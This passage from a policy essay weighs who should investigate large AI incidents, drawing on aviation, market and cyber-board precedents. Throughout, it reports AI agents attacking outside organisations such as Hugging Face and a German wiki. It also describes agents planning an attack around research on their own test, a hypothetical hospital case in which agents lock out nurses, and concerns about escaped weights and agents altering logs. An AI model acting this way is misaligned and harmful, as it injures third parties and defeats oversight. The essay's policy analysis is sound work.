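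Cruise's staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video they showed it ended with the taxi's first stop. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the staff had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The firm also found that the staff already knew about the dragging but did not mention it, and instead relied on the video to show it.

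The department learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the full video, received it on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The other penalties did not come until 2024. California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, and the federal highway safety agency fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal that let it avoid trial.

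The fines came to about $2.1 million, which General Motors could easily afford. The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads within a day. Cruise never recovered its position, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California could act that quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate, whereas most AI developers don't need an equivalent permit.

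The case also shows the danger of letting a company present the evidence at a meeting. Cruise's staff said nothing about one part of a video, and officials who did not yet have their own copy could not tell what they had missed. An AI developer presenting a few transcripts out of thousands could leave out far more, perhaps without realising it, as when Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

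### The flash crash: full records and no agreement

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent. No person could have followed the trading as it happened, because much of it was between computer programs.

The staffs of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their reconstruction nearly five months later. Their account begins with one large investor, which at 2:32 p.m. started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the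 program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused the futures market for five seconds, and prices there began to recover.

The exchange where the contracts traded soon challenged this account, arguing that the investor's sales were a small part of the market's volume and a legitimate way to reduce risk. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, an individual trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. The official reconstruction had not mentioned him. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but some economists who studied the trading data doubted that his orders had contributed much to the crash.

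This is probably the closest precedent for the July attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents also reacted to each other. The regulators had records of the trades but still could not settle the cause, because the same sale might have done little harm an hour earlier. An investigator who looks at one program at a time may find that each did what its owner had asked. An AI developer can rerun its agents with one condition changed, which regulators cannot do with the stock market.

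The regulators had also spent much of the summer of 2010 assembling data from separate exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the industry to build a single record of every order, but brokers didn't start reporting to it until 2020. So if investigators find after an accident that they need a standard recorder, they may wait years for one.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

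In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the NTSB. It began work in February 2022 and completed three reviews. The first concerned a flaw in Log4j, software that millions of computers use, and the second the hacking group Lapsus$. The third concerned Chinese hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials.

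The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The hackers had used a stolen digital key, created in 2016, to reach the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion, which the State Department discovered using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge.

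Microsoft cooperated fully and tested 46 hypotheses, but could not find out how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It told the board in November that this was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. A company's own review might not have led to this correction, because no outsider would have kept asking for it. Greene (2025), who helped design the board and later served on it, notes in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that Microsoft's chief executive responded to the report by telling the whole company to put security first.

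The board did this without the power to issue subpoenas, and its 15 members were unpaid volunteers from government agencies and private companies, according to ProPublica. Wheeler writes in *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* that after its first review the board had about five staff and $2.8 million, compared with the NTSB's 400 staff and $153 million. Wheeler adds that companies often involve their lawyers as soon as they discover an incident, and may fear losing legal privilege if they talk to the board. Investigators without subpoena power cannot compel these companies to cooperate.

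The members' outside jobs also raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a Google executive. She and two other private-sector members recused themselves from the Microsoft review, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, still complained that competitors should not sit on such a board. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, told Lawfare that private-sector members served in a personal capacity and could not share what they learned with their employers. That rule protects confidential information, but it doesn't remove the suspicion that a rival helped choose which company to investigate.

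Government members had conflicts of interest too. Biden had ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian hacking campaign that reached several federal agencies, but the board never reviewed it. The Department of Homeland Security, which housed the board, said others had already studied the attack closely. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that officials did not want to document the government's own negligence. Whatever the reason, a board inside a government department would have trouble dispelling that suspicion.

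DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (February 2024) warned that the board existed only by executive order and needed protection from changes of government. In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It did not finish that investigation. In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board, according to *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), from Senator Mark R. Warner's office.

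The board still had no members during the run of outages in November 2026. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that no federal agency had published an account examining the outages together. Members of Congress have proposed replacements that would also cover AI. Some Republicans, including the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted changes before the old board returned. The chair said the board had no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

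### How far AI resembles aviation

Aviation investigators learn partly by comparing many accidents. The NTSB reports having investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents since 1967, so it can recognise patterns that wouldn't be clear from a single crash. OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?* reprints a description from the AI Incident Database that partly credits this kind of study for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Serious AI incidents are still few and differ widely, so an AI investigator would have to rely more than the NTSB does on near misses, which are much more common. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute each had hacking tests in which agents attacked outsiders. Those cases offered a start, but nobody had the authority to compare the four sets of records.

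An AI model is something like an aircraft type. If one aircraft has a design defect, every other aircraft of that type probably has it too, and regulators can ground them all. Copies of a model are even more alike than aircraft of the same type, so a finding about one copy can justify restricting the rest. But the tools and instructions around each copy differ, and in OpenAI's tests these differences changed the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. An investigator would therefore have to determine whether a defect lay in the model or in one way of using it.

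Air crash investigators can lay out wreckage in a hangar and come back to it a year later, but much of the evidence in an AI incident disappears unless someone has chosen to save it. Microsoft's logs generally went back only 30 days, so the 2023 intrusion may have begun before the earliest date Microsoft could establish. Digital evidence does have the great advantage that it can be copied perfectly, so five teams can study the same transcripts at once.

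The party system depends on expertise being spread among organisations with opposing interests. After an air crash, the airline, the engine maker, the aircraft maker and the pilots' union all have people who understand the evidence, and each has reason to point out what the others would rather overlook. But knowledge about an advanced AI model is mostly held by one company. If the NTSB's rules had applied last July, OpenAI would have been the only party able to explain how it had trained the research model. Other developers could have supplied experts, but they are competitors, and Smith's complaint would have applied to them. An AI investigator would therefore need more technical staff than the NTSB has, and would need to offer salaries that compete with those at AI companies.

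Aviation law already has a way to handle trade secrets. The NTSB can publish an aircraft maker's trade secrets when safety requires it, after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. The company can object but has no right to redact them, because the board makes the final decision. Congress could give an AI investigator the same power. The investigator would still have to withhold some facts for security, since a full description of how agents broke into a system could help someone do it again.

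The biggest mismatch between the aviation model and AI is speed. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so a report that takes two years is still useful. An AI developer may replace a model several times in two years, and the final report would then describe a system that nobody runs. Even in aviation, investigations can be too slow. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators published a preliminary report within a month, but another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia seven months before they published their final report. The two crashes killed 346 people.

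An investigator who starts too early can also do harm. Greene argues that a cyber review should wait until responders have contained the incident, because the review would distract them, and transport accidents usually have a clearer end than intrusions do. Greene also says that telecommunications companies hesitated to share information with the federal cybersecurity agency in 2024 because they feared it would pass the information to the review board. An AI investigator could avoid some of these problems by ordering the company on the first day to preserve its evidence and leaving most interviews until the agents were under control. It could warn other developers as soon as it understood a danger, as the NTSB does when it issues urgent recommendations before an inquiry is over.

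## Who should investigate a large AI catastrophe?

A permanent investigation board with the NTSB's legal powers and many more technical specialists would probably be the best investigator. The United States has no such board for AI, so after a catastrophe the work would fall to whichever agencies had some relevant power, or to a commission that politicians set up weeks or months later. Some proposals would instead give the job to private firms, state offices or an international body. Some of these candidates could start within an hour but would explain little, while others could explain a great deal but might start after much of the evidence was gone.

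### A permanent board or an existing agency

Before this year's incidents, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents in place before the next major one.

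Lawmakers can set a permanent board's powers in advance, when no particular company is under suspicion. A board also keeps investigators separate from regulators. *Beyond Training* argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A permanent staff can work fairly quickly. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March and finished its investigation in about a year.

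Critics can fairly object that such a board can only make recommendations. The NTSB has urged for about two decades that aircraft carry equipment to receive the positions of others nearby. The FAA still had not required it when the board's chair testified about the Washington crash, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. To address this without making the board a regulator, Congress could require AI companies to reply publicly to each recommendation within, say, 30 days.

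*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes relying on a government agency instead. Developers would notify the agency of an incident within 24 hours, and it would help contain the incident and then strengthen the developer's safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). A security agency has staff with security clearances, secure computers and people on duty at night, so it could act sooner than an investigation board.

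The agency might also look for the wrong kind of cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. An agency that looks for intruders and software flaws could make the same mistake and close the case once it had blocked the attack route. It would also have to judge its own decision to intervene or wait. The agency should therefore contain the incident and leave someone else to explain it. Some people have doubts about even this narrower role. Hugging Face's chief executive supports mandatory public reporting of attacks by agents but stopped short of backing the shutdown bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

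### Private firms and special commissions

Private firms already employ many of the specialists an investigation would need. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, six House members from both parties have proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors the Commerce Department would accredit. Singh (2026) notes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that OpenAI has endorsed mandatory independent verification. Insurers could also create demand for such firms. Trout and colleagues note that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity.

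An auditor checks a company against a standard, usually at an agreed time, whereas an investigator has to follow the evidence. Accredited investigators would therefore need a legal right to read transcripts, interview staff and examine the model. Financial conflicts of interest are harder to solve. A firm that hopes a developer will hire it again next year has a reason to be lenient, and an insurer may prefer a cause that its policy excludes. A public authority could assign firms to cases and pay them from a levy on developers. Developers could then no longer choose their investigators, but firms would still have a reason to be lenient if they hoped for other work from the industry.

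After the July attack, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called for a congressional investigation. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls for the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. After a catastrophe, Congress could go further and create a special commission of respected members from both parties. The commission could examine the government's mistakes as well as the company's, and victims' families might trust it more than an agency they had never heard of.

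The main drawback of a commission is delay. Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, more than 14 months after the attacks. With the same delay after an AI incident, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have destroyed the relevant ones about 13 months before the commission existed. Commissions can also lack power. Congress did not give subpoena power to President Obama's commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

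NASA activated an investigation board on the day the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because it had written the plan beforehand. Critics then questioned the board's independence from NASA, and NASA amended the board's charter. Congress could prepare for an AI catastrophe and avoid that dispute by writing a commission's charter itself in advance. The charter could give the commission subpoena power and include an automatic order to preserve evidence.

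### States and international bodies

Utah could start investigating AI incidents without waiting for Congress. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts some companies from state rules while they try out products under supervision. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, designed for the office in spring 2026. Officials, developers and outside experts would look for root causes together, and participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. Michelle Sipics, who wrote the framework, modelled it on aviation and health care, which emphasise prevention over enforcement.

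The state could presumably withdraw an exemption from a company that broke its pledge, but a developer that never joined the programme would have made no such pledge. State attorneys general can compel more information and share it with each other. Alabama is likely to share OpenAI's answers with other states, according to a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

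The FRONTIER Act could weaken state bodies by overriding state AI laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill doesn't tie this override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the ban on state rules would remain in force. A state investigator would be safest with powers from general law, which the bill does not override.

An international body could see patterns that no country sees alone, a point that *Who Can Say No?* (2026) attributes to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The paper proposes an independent foundation, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands, that would issue emergency statements after incidents and publish judgements on whether AI companies had given real answers about who can stop their systems. A satisfactory answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone had carried out or independently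 tested. The foundation's publications could embarrass an evasive company, but it would not be a regulator or test models, and it could not demand a transcript.

A body with stronger powers would depend on governments that can withdraw their consent. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint United Nations team that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The next year, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to let its staff do that work. An AI body could also decide by majority, but it would still need the United States or China to let its investigators in.

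### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that lawmakers adopt each proposal in a reasonable form.

| Candidate | Independence | Legal power | Technical skill | Speed | Handling of secrets | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent board | High, if members have fixed terms | Strong | Good, after years of hiring | Days | Good, with cleared staff | High, once it has a record |
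| Security agency | Low if the government is involved | Strong in an emergency | Better on intrusions than on models | Minutes to hours | Very good | Mixed, since it publishes little |
| Accredited firms | Depends on who pays and chooses | Only what a statute gives them | Good from the start | Days | Good, under contract | Low if the company picks them |
| Special commission | High | Strong only with subpoenas | Borrowed | Months, unless prepared | Fair | High, if both parties support it |
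| State bodies | Fairly high | Limited by state and federal law | Thin | Days to weeks | Varies | Fairly high locally |
| International body | High from companies, low from powerful states | Weak | Potentially broad | Slow | Poor, since states withhold | Potentially high across borders |

No candidate is good at everything, but several could work together. A security agency would stop the system and preserve the evidence. From the first day, a permanent board would be in charge of explaining the event. Accredited firms could lend the board specialists. Congress would still need a commission if the board or the government had contributed to the disaster.

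### Safety findings and criminal trials

When people have died, prosecutors have to consider charges, so a safety board cannot promise witnesses that they will not be prosecuted. Promising witnesses too much protection can also ruin a prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, limited immunity so that he would testify. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial, even though prosecutors had sealed their own evidence before he testified.

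The board and the prosecutors can share copies of the transcripts, but the board should keep compelled interviews to itself and speak to likely defendants last. Otherwise, employees will be cautious about what they say. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama set no date limit when it asked who had raised safety concerns.

Company lawyers are also preparing for investigators. A National Law Review article advises AI companies to commission a privileged risk assessment before any subpoena or incident, partly to test whether internal evidence supports their public safety claims. Such assessments may well make products safer, but privilege would also keep most investigators from seeing some of a company's frankest analysis.

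Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on a model's behaviour, rather than on management's decisions and the environment management designed, risk helping the company defend itself. They are right that "the agent went rogue" is a poor finding. But a safety board can describe a manager's decision in detail without ruling on guilt, as the NTSB did in its Uber investigation. An inquiry that left out the model's training would also miss causes.

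### Publishing without teaching

AI makes it harder to decide what to publish, because agents as well as people could learn from a full account of a disaster. In July, OpenAI's agents planned their attack partly around a research paper on their own test. A report describing behaviour that investigators had missed could end up in the next model's training data.

Computer security researchers partly solve this problem by reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishing it later, often after 90 days. The delay works when the maker can repair the flaw in time, but nobody can promise to correct a model's tendencies in 90 days. A board could publish the causes and recommendations at once, and give the operational details only to the developers and defenders who need them. It should set a date for reconsidering whether to withhold each detail. Hospitals would also need some details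 immediately, such as which version of an agent to switch off.

### Experts with conflicts of interest

The people best able to interpret the evidence often work for AI companies or test their models. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to Trout and colleagues' insurance report. Outside testers have been involved in incidents themselves. AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations in July. Irregular's test environments featured in the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure of another incident, in which a model attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target.

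Even a government tester may struggle. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AISI's staff evaluate systems that may be better than they are at important tasks, and that AISI's mandate changed twice in 15 months.

A board could borrow experts from rival companies, because excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would leave too few investigators. It could publish the experts' interests and keep them out of the final analysis, but it would still need its own staff to check their work. Paying 100 specialists $600,000 each would cost $60 million a year, which is almost 40 per cent of the NTSB's $153 million budget but far less than a catastrophe would cost.

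### When the government uses the system

The Pentagon has signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others as part of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If one of these systems killed people, officials who had bought it, approved its use or come to depend on it would have reasons to limit the inquiry, and they could classify the evidence.

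A reporting programme proposed for the Defense Department (Mondaq, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD*) could help the military learn from its mistakes, but the department would still be investigating itself. The NTSB's investigation of the Washington air crash is a better precedent. The board examined a collision that involved an Army helicopter and found that the design of the airspace, which another federal agency oversees, posed an intolerable risk. An AI board would need investigators with security clearances and a rule that no agency using the system could set the scope of the investigation. Members of Congress with clearances could check whether officials had classified a fact to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

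### A hypothetical case: agents in hospitals

In this invented case, set in March 2027, AI agents built by a Californian developer order medicines for 60 hospitals in Ohio, Germany and England. The hospitals buy the service from a German software company. At 02:00 on a Monday, the agents begin cancelling orders they have mistaken for duplicates. When nurses restore the orders, the agents cancel them again and lock the nurses' accounts. Nine patients die by Wednesday night.

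| Time | Who holds the main evidence | Who could demand it | What nobody could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The hospitals, the software company and the developer | No authority knows yet; hospitals can examine their own systems | The exact text in the chips' memory, unless someone logged it |
| 72 hours | The same organisations | Police and prosecutors, each in their own country | Records that hospitals overwrote while restoring service |
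| 15 days | The developer, with partial copies held by police | American prosecutors; the European Commission, for documents and tests of the model | Transcripts from hospitals whose contracts said to store nothing |
| Six months | Several separate inquiries and the companies' lawyers | Courts hearing lawsuits; Congress, by subpoena | One complete set, because no authority can make everyone pool their evidence |

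In the first hour, the hospitals think criminals have attacked them. They can disconnect the AI agents and go back to paper. They should copy their logs before restoring anything, but few will while patients are waiting for medicine. No official has clear power to make the developer stop the model in all three countries, and nobody yet knows that the model needs to be stopped.

At 72 hours the cause is still unclear. The software company suspects that someone stole its passwords. European and British data protection law gives the hospitals 72 hours to report that they have lost access to patient records, so their reports are due early on Thursday. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* describes how victims in this position make legally important decisions while others hold the facts. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) says victims have the same duties to notify when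 the attacker is an AI, though it is less clear who is responsible for an agent's acts.

The developer's own reporting deadlines start only when it connects its model to the deaths, at 14:00 on Thursday. If patients are still in danger, California's law requires it to alert a suitable authority by Friday afternoon. New York's 72-hour deadline falls on Sunday. The EU's two-day deadline applies to a "serious and irreversible" disruption, but the developer's lawyers could argue that hospitals working on paper have recovered, so the disruption is not irreversible. If that argument succeeded, the developer would have ten days from Thursday to report the deaths.

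By day 15 the Commission should have a first report, but California's full report is not due until day 18. The FBI has a warrant for the developer's transcripts. German prosecutors have seized the software company's servers, and an English coroner has opened an investigation into the deaths in England. Neither the prosecutors nor the coroner can compel the Californian engineers to explain how they trained the model. The EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the software company has no duty under them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even when they do apply, a company in its position must investigate an incident but has no specific duty to report the result.

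Six months later, the developer has replaced the model and families are suing in three countries. The FBI has found no evidence that anyone intended harm and has published nothing. The coroner can issue a report on preventing future deaths, which is perhaps the closest anyone will have come to a safety finding. A British organisation would have to reply within 56 days, but the coroner has little power over a company in California. A permanent American board could have interviewed the engineers and issued urgent recommendations within those six months, though it could not have recovered transcripts that nobody stored.

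### What changes at catastrophic scale

Hospital staff in the invented case could switch the agents off, but in a larger catastrophe the system might still be running while people investigated it. *…but have the weights left the server?* calls for every developer whose AI escapes to demonstrate that no copy is running on someone else's computer, though it doesn't consider it very likely that one escaped in July. Records of outgoing traffic would help, because a terabyte of model weights would take more than two hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection, which should be visible. But those records would be reliable only if the agents had been unable to alter them. Investigators would also need to keep their plans and messages off any system the agents might read.

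Investigators might be unable to trust their own AI tools either. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so the model under suspicion could easily be the one that police, hospitals and investigators all use. Shutting it down everywhere would leave investigators without the tool they need to read the transcripts. A board could prepare by storing an older model from a different developer on isolated computers and testing it in advance.

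The disaster might also damage the institutions that should respond. Investigators can't serve a warrant if the courts are closed, or compare evidence with another country if the networks are down. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of economic output. Governments would rightly put food, power and medical care first. The evidence would survive only if someone had already arranged for copies of it in several places, printed instructions and deputies who could take over.

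### Learning from near misses

A near miss is easier to investigate than a catastrophe because the model still exists, the offices still have power, and fewer people fear prison. Near misses are also more common. Suppose one escape in 200 led to deaths, independently of the others. On average, 199 harmless escapes would come before the first fatal one. If investigators used the early cases to prevent half of all later escapes, the first fatal one would take about twice as long to happen. They may not be able to prevent it altogether. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites normal accident theory, which implies that severe incidents in such complex systems are inevitable over time.

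Investigators cannot study a near miss that a company does not disclose. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, much like the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although some employees had known for weeks. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such attacks and said it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

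Other dangerous industries track near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. One proposed federal database would require reports of deaths and other severe events and accept voluntary reports of near misses. A supporter told Bloomberg Government that the government typically learns about AI failures from the media (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that overly broad disclosure rules could burden developers (*Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*).

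Thierer's objection is a good argument against a rule covering all of the tens of thousands of incidents companies are now sorting. But under a voluntary system, OpenAI could have kept quiet about the wiki. A narrower duty to report would cover only near misses serious enough for a full inquiry, including any in which an agent reached an outside system without permission. Reporting could also bring some protection. American pilots who report an accidental violation to NASA's confidential system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the FAA, and Trout and colleagues recommend a similar anonymised database for AI.

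Near misses may also become harder to see. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, which mostly selects for misbehaviour that is harder to detect. If so, and if companies keep this year's transcripts, investigators could learn things from them that later transcripts will not show.
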